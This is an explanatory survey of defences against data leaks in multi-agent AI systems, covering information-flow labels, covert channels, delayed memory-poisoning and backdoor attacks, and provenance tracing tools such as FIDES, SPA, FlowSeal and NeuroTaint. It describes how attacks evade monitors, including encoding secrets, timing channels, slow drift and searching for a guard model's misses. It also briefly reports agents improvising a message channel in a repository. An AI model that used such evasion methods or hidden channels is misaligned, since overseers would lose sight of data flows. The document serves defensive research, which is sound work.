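
*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) extends this to agent programs that might never finish. An outsider could learn something from seeing that a program is still running, but security researchers often accept that small leak to get a definition they can enforce. Its definition also allows the leak, with a limit that depends on how likely the program is to never finish.

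Noninterference compares runs, so a record of one run cannot show whether it holds. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) generalizes this distinction. A trace is the record of one execution, and a trace property is a rule that each trace satisfies or breaks by itself. "Never post to an unknown site" is a trace property, because an auditor can check it by reading one log. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, a condition on the whole set of traces a system could produce. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) proposes two logics for stating such conditions, because the standard logics for specifying how software behaves can refer to only one execution at a time.

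Suppose the publishing agent has two versions. Version A posts an update every ten minutes during any outage. Version B posts every ten minutes if a hospital is affected and once an hour otherwise. When an outage hits a hospital, both versions produce the same log, but outsiders can infer whether a hospital is affected only from version B's timing. A monitor that reads only this log can't distinguish the two versions, so it will either raise a false alarm on version A or miss the leak from version B.

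*Local Allow, Global Deny* shows that no monitor that examines one run at a time can catch every flow that depends on an agent's choices without also raising false alarms. Any single trace could have come from a system that can produce only that trace, and such a system satisfies noninterference because there is no other trace to compare it with.

Full noninterference is also stricter than most operators want. The status page is supposed to report that forty accounts lost service, a number that comes from the customer database. Different data would have produced a different number, so the team fails the test even though it did its job properly. The operator has to make an exception for the count, which is a form of declassification. *PACE* (2026), a method for controlling agents' tool calls, treats probabilistic noninterference as a yardstick and does not claim to achieve it.

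### Over-approximating, guessing or testing a counterfactual

A monitor can over-approximate, meaning it treats every output that might depend on the secret as if it did. Taint tracking does this by marking data from a sensitive source and everything software derives from it. According to *Local Allow, Global Deny*, it can catch every flow of marked data to an output within a single run, but with some false alarms. With a language model there can be many false alarms, because anything the model writes after reading the customer database might depend on it. A cautious tracker would mark all of notes.txt, including the sentence about the failed server.

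A monitor can also flag runs by features that tend to accompany a leak or an attack. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) tested a simple version on 12,536 synthetic agent runs, 5,536 of which contained a successful attack. A statistical classifier that used only surface features found 55.4% of the attacks, but it found 23.1% of those in which the agent acted on a planted instruction after a delay and 8.2% of those in which the attack only partly took over the agent.

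This was a baseline, and better detectors presumably exist. But a stronger model is not necessarily reliable. When Pinjari had a language model screen the runs, harmless runs designed to look suspicious fooled it. The runs also came from one open model that followed set protocols, so the percentages may not carry over to real systems.

The third option is a counterfactual test, which replays the run with the suspect content replaced and checks whether the outcome changes. This comes closest to the definition of noninterference because it supplies the second run that the definition requires for comparison. It can also expose a memory that looks normal, which a search for suspicious content would miss.

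However, replays take a lot of computation. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that leaving out each of an agent's *K* retrieved memories in turn takes *K* replays, and each replay must regenerate and re-evaluate the agent's actions. Because the model's choices are partly random, one replay per memory may not be enough. With ten memories and twenty replays of each, checking a single post would take 200 extra runs. The replays also need simulated tools, or they would send the data out again.

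Leaving out one item at a time can also give the wrong answer. If two notes mention the hospital, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the agent behaves as before and the test would suggest that neither note mattered. Trying every combination of ten notes would take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 replays, even if each were run only once.

For ordinary programs, researchers can sometimes avoid replays by proving a property of every pair of runs at once. One method joins two copies of the program and checks mathematically that their public outputs always agree. *PACE* explains that this is hard with agents because the proof needs an accurate model of both runs, and the code of a tool or skill doesn't determine what inputs the agent will give it. The same skill can lead to different behaviour with every new request, tool result or piece of injected text, and no audit of the skill can list them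 all.

### Channels that nobody designed to carry data

These methods all assume that the monitor covers every output an outsider can observe. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson showed how hard that is to guarantee. He considered a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to keep it from passing the data to the program's owner.

Lampson listed several ways the program could do so. If it has memory, it can keep the data until its owner next runs the program. It can write the data to a file for the owner to collect later, or encode some of it in the customer's bill. It can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, which another program can measure. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, meaning a channel not intended to carry information at all.

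For the outage team, notes.txt corresponds to the file, and the status post corresponds to the bill because the team has to send it and it can carry more than it should. The timing of the posts is a covert channel. An operator can easily overlook a channel, as when OpenAI's agents left messages for each other in a repository meant for installing software.

One of Lampson's rules applies directly to teams of agents. If a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the customer must confine that program too. Restricting the records agent therefore achieves little unless the operator also restricts the agents that read its notes. Isolating the whole team would close every channel, but the publishing agent could then no longer do its job of communicating with the outside.

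How much covert channels matter depends on the cause of the leak. A careless agent copies data into an ordinary message or file, so it has no reason to use a covert channel. An agent that is controlled by an attacker or evading its rules might use one. Cai and colleagues exclude text with hidden encodings from the attacks they consider, so their results provide little evidence about agents that deliberately disguise data. An operator can remove some covert channels with little effort. For example, if the software releases status updates at fixed times, their timing reveals nothing about the customers.

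### Effects that appear only later

Even a check that covers the right channel can come too early, because a planted memory can influence an agent long after the agent saved it. In an article for The Conversation, a computer scientist at the University of Regina describes research on this problem with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory, covering chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. They tracked how each agent's behaviour changed over time instead of recording only whether the attack succeeded.

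Some attacks were hard to tell apart from normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Slow-drift and backdoor-trigger attacks in particular could get past evaluations that looked at steps individually, and became apparent only through their effects in later interactions. In some runs, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack developed. A reviewer who sees suspicious behaviour fade therefore cannot conclude that the attack has failed. The researchers recommend judging an agent over a whole sequence of interactions.

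The article gives no detection rates, and the attacks were simulated. They also changed agents' behaviour and did not necessarily extract data. The study is therefore evidence that step-by-step evaluation can miss delayed effects, but it doesn't show how often such evaluation would miss a leak. Pinjari's low detection rate for delayed attacks also suggests that delayed effects can be missed. Careless leaks can be delayed too. If a tester examined the outage team just after the records agent saved its notes, the team would pass because no data would have left the company yet.

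### When a handover and a leak look the same

Monitoring the whole sequence of calls may still miss a leak, because permitted work can produce the same sequence. The outage team makes the same calls in the same order during every outage. The notes usually contain only the cause and the number of accounts, but in the leak they also contain customer details.

Cai and colleagues describe this problem in the patient note case, where an agent collected webpages and then wrote a memo. A rule that flags every path from collecting webpages to writing a report would catch the leak, but it would also flag ordinary research that uses the same two tools and passes on nothing sensitive.

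Some sequences are more distinctive. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) examines poisoned memories in systems where agents look up where to send things through a visible memory call. In those systems, a successful attack required the agent to recall a fact from memory before it sent an email. That sequence could be a useful warning sign for an agent that rarely does this in its normal work. But an assistant that routinely looks up a colleague's address before sending would trigger a false alarm with every email.

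If the outage team handles 200 outages a year and leaks customer details in one of them, an alarm based on the sequence of calls would go off 200 times for one leak. Reading the text of each post would reduce the false alarms, but the text alone doesn't always show whether a post is a leak. The publishing agent might be allowed to send a customer's name to that customer's technical contact but not to put it on a public page. A detector therefore needs to determine where the text came from and whether the policy allows this recipient to have it.

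## How do labels on files and memory entries flag a forbidden flow?

Software outside the agents can label every agent, file and memory entry by how confidential its data is, and update the labels whenever an agent reads or writes. Before an agent sends anything out, the software compares the agent's label with what the destination may receive. It doesn't need to recognise sensitive text, so it can flag a leak even if an agent has reworded the data or left it in a file for weeks.

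This technique is called information-flow control. Dorothy Denning set out its mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), and recent designs for AI agents still use it.

### Three rules for a shared file

Denning's model has a set of labels and an order that defines where data may go. The outage team needs only two labels, Public and Customer, with the order Public ⊑ Customer, so data may move from a place labelled Public to one labelled Customer, but not the other way. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that covers both. Public ⊔ Customer = Customer, so a note that mixes a public fact with a customer's name gets the label Customer.

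If *L*(*x*) is the label of *x*, three rules can follow data through a shared store:

1. When agent *A* writes to file *f*, the file's label rises to include the agent's: *L*(*f*) becomes *L*(*f*) ⊔ *L*(*A*).
2. When agent *B* reads the file, the agent's label rises to include the file's: *L*(*B*) becomes *L*(*B*) ⊔ *L*(*f*).
3. Agent *B* may send data to destination *d* only if *L*(*B*) ⊑ *L*(*d*).

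The table applies these rules to the original outage example. The status page may receive only public data.

| Step | Records agent | notes.txt | Publishing agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Public | Public | Public | |
| The records agent queries the customer database | Customer | Public | Public | Allowed |
| The records agent writes its findings | Customer | Customer | Public | Allowed |
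| The publishing agent opens notes.txt | Customer | Customer | Customer | Allowed |
| The publishing agent tries to post an update | Customer | Customer | Customer | Blocked |

Permission checks allowed all four actions. The third rule blocks the last one because notes.txt has carried the database's label to the publishing agent. The rule would still block it if three more agents had passed the notes along, or if the publishing agent had described the dental practice and the two schools without naming them. It would also block an update that mentioned only the failed server, which is the main weakness of these rules.

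Most organisations need more than two labels. One common scheme labels data with the set of people who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a ticket, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a billing note, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. The join of two labels is the overlap between their sets of readers, and a more restrictive label has fewer readers. A second label can record trustworthiness as the set of people who may have written the data. Joining two of these labels combines their sets, because anyone who contributed to either source may have influenced the result.

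Each memory entry also has a label and follows the same rules. A search that returns five entries raises the agent's label to the join of all five, even if the agent needed only one. The memory service can avoid this by leaving out entries that the agent's task doesn't permit it to receive.

The rules work only if the labels start out correct and agents can't change them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore counts the labels and the code that updates them among the parts of a system that must be trusted. The software also has to cover every place where agents can store data, because labels on ordinary files and memory entries would not have followed data through the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

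### Labels inside an agent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels everything an agent handles for confidentiality and trust. The design centres on the planner, the part of the agent's software that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy and blocks any call that breaks it.

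Costa and colleagues give two example policies. The first allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second allows a call that sends data only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data.

The second policy is needed to stop careless leaks like the one in the original outage example, which the first policy would have allowed. Costa and colleagues note that an operator could enforce only the first policy and assume that any release of confidential data in a trusted context is intentional. El Yagoubi and colleagues found frequent oversharing in tests without an attack, which suggests that this assumption is unsafe.

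These policies can stop a simple planner from doing what the user asked. Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails and send them to a colleague on Slack. Emails are untrusted, so reading them makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the first policy then blocks the Slack message. FIDES instead stores the emails in hidden variables and shows the model only the variables' names. The model can write a call that sends the contents of a variable, and the software fills in the text. The choice to send a message and the choice of recipient remain trusted, while the text keeps its own label.

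Some tasks require information from inside a variable. For these, the planner can pass the variable to a separate model that has no tools and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list. A yes or no is enough, for example, to determine whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES records the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but reject free text from the same email.

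### What FIDES guarantees

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that if an agent makes the same series of tool calls, a different secret would not change anything written to public places. The guarantee does not cover what an outsider could learn from the agent's choice of calls, or from side channels such as timing.

The guarantee is therefore weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues chose it because noninterference would essentially require banning every call that might write to a public place once the agent has read anything secret. Systems that track data on phones and in web browsers make a similar compromise. The guarantee covers a copied customer list, but not necessarily an agent that posts more often when a hospital is affected.

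### FIDES in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. They compared it with a basic planner that puts every tool result straight into the conversation. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo still counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected these by hand and rejected them, in part because the benchmark sometimes counted calls that the policy had blocked.

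The basic planner with checks was just as secure, so hidden variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Setting | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
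| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with checks, and Costa and colleagues report an advantage of 16% with the reasoning model o1. But with GPT-4o it completed about 34 points fewer than the basic planner without checks. Some of the failures were intended, because several banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids for untrusted files. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or made an unnecessary call that lowered the trust level of the conversation. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may handle the variables better.

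The tests provide less evidence about leaks between agents. FIDES ran as a single agent, and it hid data in variables only because the data was untrusted, not because it was confidential. The tests also left out restricted answers such as yes or no, because few tasks needed them. In the formal model, tools read and write a shared data store in which every item has a label, so the same rules could cover several agents, but Costa and colleagues did not test this.

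Labels would also be harder to assign in a real company. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. Conversely, company policy may say that a recipient should not use an email for a particular task, even though they can read it.

### A ledger for the workspace

Hegelich and colleagues label files that several coding agents share. Their system, ActiveSecHarness, includes a workspace provenance ledger that records a label for each file and each agent and uses the write and read rules above. The ledger also records what kinds of action contributed to a file, such as reading a secret, and passes that history to any agent that opens the file.

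Each label has two parts. One shows whether the data is Public or Sensitive, and the other shows how far to trust it, from Trusted through Sanitized and Derived to Untrusted. The parts need to be separate because an agent can make text safer to read without making it less confidential. For example, removing hidden characters from a file may make it more trustworthy, but any password in it is still Sensitive. Only redaction or an operator's authorisation can change Sensitive to Public.

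The labels determine what an agent may do next. After reading untrusted text, an agent may inspect local files but not change them or run programs. Once it has turned an outside bug report into a structured summary, its trust label becomes Derived, and it may edit files and run tests without network access. If its data is Sensitive, it may not use the network or run arbitrary commands, whatever the data's trust label.

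Hegelich and colleagues tested the ledger on 12 attacks and 12 ordinary software tasks, each with five steps. They compared it with two simpler checks, a stateless policy and a taint lock. The stateless policy judged each call separately and allowed the tools, folders and websites that the ordinary tasks required. The taint lock had a single on-off flag. Once an agent had read outside text or a sensitive file, the lock stopped it from writing files, running programs or using the network.

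| Check | Attacks blocked (95% confidence interval) | Ordinary tasks blocked (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless policy | 8 of 12 (35% to 90%) | 0 of 12 (0% to 26%) |
| One-bit taint lock | 12 of 12 (74% to 100%) | 10 of 12 (52% to 98%) |
| Workspace provenance ledger | 12 of 12 (74% to 100%) | 0 of 12 (0% to 26%) |

One of the attacks that the stateless policy missed was a leak between agents much like the outage example, except that the first agent encoded the secret before writing it to notes.txt. The policy let the second agent send the encoded secret out because the website was on the allowed list, but the ledger blocked the send because notes.txt was labeled Sensitive. A search for an exact copy of the secret would have missed the encoded version.

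In one of the other three misses, text in a bug report led an agent to run a command, which trust labels can prevent. The second involved an archive built to write outside its folder, and the third involved a program disguised as an ordinary file. Other parts of ActiveSecHarness inspect files for these last two problems, and the ledger was tested with those parts while the stateless policy was not. So only two of the four extra catches clearly test the labels.

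The one-bit lock failed because ten of the ordinary tasks began with outside input, such as a bug report or a crash log, and the lock then blocked the agent as soon as it tried to edit code or run tests. The ledger permitted this work largely because it labeled summaries as Derived. Treating summaries this way is somewhat questionable, since Wang and Zhang found that two models copied planted text into their summaries in every run. The Derived label still blocks network access, but an agent could write the planted text into a file for others to read.

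The confidence intervals are wide, and the ledger's false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% even if the test cases were a random sample of real work. The system's designers wrote the cases, so they were not a random sample. The tests also used structured descriptions of tool calls, not live agents choosing their own actions. In a separate test on single calls, the system first blocked 124 of 132 attacks, then all 132 after the designers added rules for the gaps they had found. The ledger's perfect score shows that the rules work on the cases its designers had in mind, but it is weak evidence of how often real agents would get past them.

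The added processing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. Updating the ledger took about 24 microseconds per step in long runs, and the full set of checks took about 267 microseconds. A call to a language model usually takes far longer.

### Label creep

Over time, restrictive labels can spread until agents can no longer do ordinary work. This label creep happens in agent systems mainly because models mix their inputs and some systems never lower a file's label.

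A conventional program can track which variables it used to calculate a result, but a language model takes in its whole context window at once, and nobody can reliably tell from the answer which parts influenced it. FIDES therefore labels the answer with the join of all the labels in the conversation the model read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes separating these influences as an open research problem.

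The outage team's records agent queries the customer database during every outage, so its notes always get the label Customer, which then passes to the publishing agent. The software therefore blocks every update, producing as many false alarms as an alarm based on the sequence of calls.

A file's label can cause further trouble after its contents change. Under the ledger's write rule, a file's new label always includes its old one. If an administrator replaces the customer data in notes.txt with a blank page, the file keeps the label Customer, and every agent that opens it receives that label too. Hegelich and colleagues provide for redaction and authorised declassification but give no rule for an ordinary overwrite.

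When a tool writes to an item in the FIDES data store, the item gets a new label based on the call and on everything the tool may have read, and the old label does not automatically carry over. This avoids the problem with the blank page, but it is safe only when the tool replaces the whole item. If a tool adds a public sentence to a confidential file, the new label has to include the old one. An operator could replace the label when a tool overwrites the whole item and join the old and new labels in every other case.

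Replacing the label doesn't help if the writer's own label is restrictive. When the records agent overwrites notes.txt after querying the database, the new contents are still labelled Customer. Starting a fresh session for each outage limits how long an agent's label lasts, because the new context window is empty. But the agent picks up the restrictive label again when it queries the database for the next outage.

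Labelling smaller units of data also helps. FIDES can label each field of a tool's result instead of the whole result. If the outage software recorded the cause, the number of accounts and the customer names in separate fields, the publishing agent could read the cause without the names. Each field's label would have to come from the system that produced the field. If the records agent had filled in all three fields after reading the database, they would all get the label Customer.

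### Keeping only the inputs that mattered

One response to label creep is to identify the inputs the model actually used. As Costa and colleagues describe it, Siddiqui and colleagues' *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes finding a smaller set of messages that influence the answer, then having the model write the answer again from that set alone. The new answer is about as useful as the first, but its label can be less restrictive.

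The model writes the answer again using only the messages the software kept, so it can't copy a customer's name from a message the software left out. If the software instead kept the original answer and changed its label based on a guess about which inputs had mattered, a wrong guess would let confidential text through. When the model writes a new answer, a wrong guess is more likely to make that answer worse than to cause a leak. A small leak can remain, because the secret data may have affected which messages the software kept.

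For the outage team, this method would remove the label from the sentence about the failed server, which depends on a system log and not on the database. It would keep the label on the statement that forty accounts lost service, because the model can't work out the number without customer data. The method can remove overly cautious labels, but it can't determine whether the team may publish something that does come from the database.

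The extra analysis and the second answer also take more time and computation. Costa and colleagues' framework could include the method, but they did not use it in FIDES. Siddiqui and colleagues suggested using it in agents but did not explore this further, so the results for model answers do not show how well it would work over a long task with many tools.

### Labels on a complete plan

Another approach is to plan the whole task before the agent reads any data. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a model writes one complete plan for each request, using a small language that shows which steps depend on which earlier results. Software checks the labels along those dependencies, and no tool runs until the whole plan has passed. Girrens and Wang tested this design on tasks that span several requests.

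This reduces label creep because the planner never reads the tool results. If step 4 uses only the result of step 2, it doesn't inherit a label from step 3. A separate model may still have to summarise several pieces of text within one step, and that summary inherits all of their labels.

SPA also tracks whether a result determines which steps run, such as when a plan sends an update only if a hospital is affected. This covers some of the implicit flows that explicit secrecy leaves out.

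When the request is finished, SPA saves each result as an artifact with its own label. A later planner sees a description of the artifact but not its contents. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay the invoice on Tuesday. An attacker has put a false account number in the invoice. On Tuesday, the planner can refer to the saved invoice without reading any instructions hidden in it. The account number is still labelled untrusted when the software checks the payment.

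The same method could preserve a Customer label between two agents' sessions. It labels each result separately, so an old confidential artifact doesn't make a new public one confidential. That does happen under the ledger's rules when agents keep reusing one file.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on their own version of the benchmark, which links tasks across several requests. Attacks succeeded in none of the original tests and 0.2% of the linked ones. This protection had large drawbacks, as the table shows.

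| Measure | Labels not enforced | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, original AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Tasks completed, linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| Saved artifacts reused when available | 95.4% | 89.9% |

Most of the loss came from rules against using untrusted results in actions that require trusted data, which many legitimate tasks need to do. For example, an agent that pays invoices may have no source for the account number except the invoice. Hiding the contents of saved artifacts from the planner was a smaller problem, because the artifacts remained easy to reuse.

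These figures mostly measure the loss from protecting agents against untrusted data, so an operator who enforced only confidentiality might lose less. Girrens and Wang's main results don't show the loss from enforcing confidentiality alone. Their tests also covered one agent over time, not several agents with different permissions.

When SPA rejects a plan, the planner gets no explanation and can't try again, so it can't keep revising an unsafe plan until a version passes. FIDES notifies the model when it blocks a call, so the agent can try another way to finish the task. SPA's approach is safer if an attacker can influence the planner, but an accidental mistake in the plan ends the task.

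### Lowering a label on purpose

Even with more precise labels, the operator has to decide whether the outage team may publish the number of affected accounts. This means authorising declassification by specifying exactly what may leave and who or what may approve it.

A narrow rule is easier to check than a general one. For example, the operator could allow a program to count the affected accounts and label only the resulting number Public. The records agent could then pass on that number without a model having to judge whether a paragraph revealed too much, and the names would keep the label Customer.

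Answer types like those in FIDES could limit how much information such a release reveals. An answer that must be one of *k* possible values can carry at most log₂ *k* bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a whole number from 0 to 1,023 carries at most ten. Free text has no comparable limit unless the software restricts its length.

This limit applies to each answer, so an attacker who can ask a hundred yes-or-no questions may learn up to a hundred bits. Even one bit can be highly sensitive if it reveals, for example, whether a named patient has a disease. An operator therefore needs to consider both what an answer means and how much information it can carry.

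Hegelich and colleagues also restrict who can lower a label. Their software can redact recognised secrets, or an operator can approve a release, but an agent can't declare its own data public. Their account is inconsistent about whether cleaning up a file's structure affects its confidentiality. Under the formal rules it doesn't, but the description of one test suggests that such cleaning can permit a network call. The formal rule is safer, because removing odd characters doesn't remove a secret.

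### Checking the content at release

In September 2026, Shim, Karim and colleagues proposed in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* using a second model to decide whether an outgoing message contains protected data. Their system, FlowSeal, is for personal assistants that hold one person's private information and receive requests from others.

FlowSeal stores protected records with their owners and permitted recipients. Software outside the agent logs which of these records the agent reads. If the agent summarizes two records, anyone who receives the summary needs permission for both.

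Every attempt to write or share data then goes through a check:

1. If the data's owner has marked the recipient as trusted, the software allows the message.
2. If the recipient is on a blocked list, the software stops it.
3. For anyone else, a separate model compares the message with the protected records that the agent has read. It answers SAFE only if nothing in the message comes from them, and BLOCKED otherwise.

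The agent can also ask the owner to approve the release of particular records. The approval should cover only those records, because the software doesn't check messages to a trusted recipient.

The separate model handles label creep by checking the message itself. After reading a customer record, the publishing agent could still post that a server had failed, because nothing in that message comes from the record. The check shows that the label was too cautious. Shim and colleagues call this declassification, but declassification really means releasing information that did come from a protected source, as the owner's approval does.

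As written, the check would block the statement that forty accounts lost service, because the number comes from customer records. The outage team would need the owner's approval or a rule that permits the count.

Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly outputs SAFE. This is a large exception, because once the agent has read a protected record, the protection depends on that model being right about everything the agent sends to an unknown recipient. The proof shows that the agent can't skip the check, but not that the check is accurate.

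*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why a usually reliable model is a weak guard. If it stops 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it misses, and the chance of finding one grows with repeated attempts.

In tests of eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal still held leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. In one attack, an outsider invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, which made the disclosure look like ordinary teamwork. FlowSeal cut the leak rate for that attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other defences. The main tests used simulated conversations, but Shim and colleagues also ran a smaller test with live Gmail and Notion accounts.

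Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the attacks they consider, so their tests don't cover it. This matters for shared stores because an outsider's text could end up in the message that the separate model reads and might influence its answer. Isolating that model from the agent's conversation reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the model?

Costa and colleagues describe FIDES as a system in which the language model proposes a tool call, and the surrounding code checks the call's labels and stops it if it breaks the policy. Girrens and Wang also describe FIDES as blocking such calls. Shim and colleagues instead claim that the language model performs all of the policy enforcement, which would let an attacker get around the policy by confusing the model, but this doesn't match the design Costa and colleagues describe.

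FIDES assumes that the user's messages are trustworthy and that an attacker works through emails, webpages and other outside data, while in FlowSeal's tests the attacker is the person making the request. If an operator treated that person's messages as trusted, the FIDES rule against untrusted influence would provide little protection.

The confidentiality rule could still help. In one of Shim and colleagues' scenarios, a woman tries to get her ex-husband's diagnosis from another person's agent by asking it to contribute to a page she can read. If the diagnosis were labeled correctly, FIDES would block the write, whatever reason she gave, because the label would not list her as a permitted reader. The rule should also stop another of their attacks, in which the request arrives by email but the agent writes the answer on a shared page.

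In a third attack, which is harder to stop, the woman gives the agent a page of true and false claims about her ex-husband and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but she can tell which claims are true from the ones it leaves. FIDES might block the deletions if the operator treated every edit as sending information to the page's readers. Otherwise, she could learn the diagnosis from the agent's choice of calls, which explicit secrecy doesn't cover. In the live test, 34.7% of sensitive items leaked through this attack under a defence called PrivacyChecker, and none did under FlowSeal.

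Shim and colleagues did not run FIDES against any of these attacks. They explain that it was built for a different purpose and that its released code did not fit their benchmarks.

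## How can data be traced after a model has rewritten it?

A detector can compare what an agent sends out with everything that agent or an earlier one has read, checking first for exact copies, then for shared wording, then for shared meaning. If nothing matches, it can use a model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call without a particular text. NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues published in April 2026, works this way and can follow data through a memory entry that an agent saved days earlier.

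Labels show that the publishing agent may have used customer data, because it opened notes.txt. Tracing is a way to look for evidence that it did. The label rules treat an update that describes the customers the same as one that mentions only the failed server, and tracing could help to tell them apart.

### A graph of reads, writes and calls

NeuroTaint audits a run after it has finished, using a log of the user's prompts, the model's intermediate reasoning, the tool calls with their arguments and results, and everything the agent saved to memory or retrieved from it. The operator uses a policy file to list which tools are sources and which are sinks.

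NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph from the log. Each node is one tool call, with its arguments and session. Each arrow shows data passing from one call to a later one, with the evidence for that link and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The data also carries labels that identify the call it came from. Unlike the Public and Customer labels in the outage example, these labels don't record how confidential the data is.

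When an agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint stores the text's labels in the same entry. It also writes the whole graph to disk at the end of the session. When a later session retrieves the entry, it also gets the labels, which link the new session's calls to the original source.

NeuroTaint checks for leaks when an agent calls a sink, not when it retrieves a labelled entry, since the agent may read an entry without using it. At each sink call, NeuroTaint collects every source text that has a path to the call and compares each one with the call's arguments.

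For the outage team, the same graph would have to cover both agents, and the log would have to include their reads and writes of notes.txt. If the publishing agent opened the file through a script and the log recorded only that the script ran, the graph would have no arrow from notes.txt to the post.

### Four comparisons at each sink

NeuroTaint runs the comparisons in order, from the least computation to the most, and stops when one succeeds. In the formulas, *s* is the source text and *t* is an argument of the call.

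1. **Canary.** When a source tool returns text, NeuroTaint adds a unique random marker to it. If the marker appears in *t*, the score is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
2. **Shared wording.** The longest common subsequence, or LCS, is the longest series of words or characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. The score is |LCS(*s*, *t*)| / min(|*s*|, |*t*|), and 0.15 or more counts as a match.
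3. **Shared meaning.** A small language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers like those in a vector memory. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, **e**(*s*) · **e**(*t*) / (‖**e**(*s*)‖ ‖**e**(*t*)‖). A match needs 0.60, or 0.85 if the source text came out of a memory or document store.
4. **Shared meaning, piece by piece.** NeuroTaint splits *s* into chunks of a few sentences and compares each chunk with *t*. At least one chunk must pass the threshold for meaning, and the matching part must make up at least 10% of the text.

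A canary marker gives the strongest evidence but is easily lost. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' calibration, canaries alone caught 8% of leaks. NeuroTaint has to insert the marker while the agent is working, even though the audit comes later. Cai and colleagues argue that a marker at the end of a document survives most summaries that cut off the end, but cutting off the end would presumably remove the marker.

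Suppose notes.txt contains the sentence "Riverside Dental Practice and the two schools on Mill Lane lost service at nine." The publishing agent posts, "This outage has hit a dentist's surgery beside a couple of primary schools."

The post contains no canary. The two sentences share only the word "schools", and the shorter one has 13 words, so the wording score is 1/13, or about 0.08, which is too low for a match. But if the post had begun with "The" instead of "This", the sentences would also have shared "the". The score would then have been 2/13, or just over 0.15, and NeuroTaint would have reported a match. A longer source file makes such coincidences more likely, because the formula divides by the length of the shorter text.

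Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three invented ones. If the note's embedding is (2, 1, 2) and the post's is (2, 2, 1), multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each vector has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the cosine is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. This exceeds the stricter threshold of 0.85, so NeuroTaint links the post to the note although they share only one word.

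Suppose the sentence is one line in a long file about server repairs, and the embedding of the whole file is (−1, 2, 2). The cosine with the post is then 4/9, or about 0.44, which is too low. The fourth comparison solves this by isolating the line about the customers, which brings the score back up to 0.89.

### Asking what the agent would have done

The four comparisons can't find an implicit flow, because none of the source text appears in the call. If they all fail but the graph shows a path from a source to the call, NeuroTaint uses a counterfactual test. It replaces the source's result with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search found nothing, and asks a model whether the agent would still have made this call with these arguments. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

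This is a prediction of what the agent would have done. It takes much less compute than rerunning the agent many times, since each question uses 457 tokens on average, but it relies on the model's judgment. Cai and colleagues say the confidence score, which the model estimates itself, should not be read as a calibrated probability.

NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time. It reports both sources if the agent needed both to reach its decision. Like other tests that leave out one item at a time, it can miss both sources if either alone would have been enough.

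### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues found no benchmark that labels whether data from a source reached a sink, so they built TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the source is meant to reach or influence the sink. The other half are harmless, although many contain both a source and a sink. GPT-4.1-mini ran each scenario five times, and a scenario counted as flagged if the detector flagged at least three runs.

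NeuroTaint flagged 93.5% of the scenarios that contained a real flow (a recall of 0.935), and 92.1% of the scenarios it flagged contained one (a precision of 0.921). A baseline modelled on FIDES had a recall of 0.540 and a precision of 0.505.

| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real flows** | | | |
| Canary, shared wording, or a match in part of a long text | 75 | 75 | 51 |
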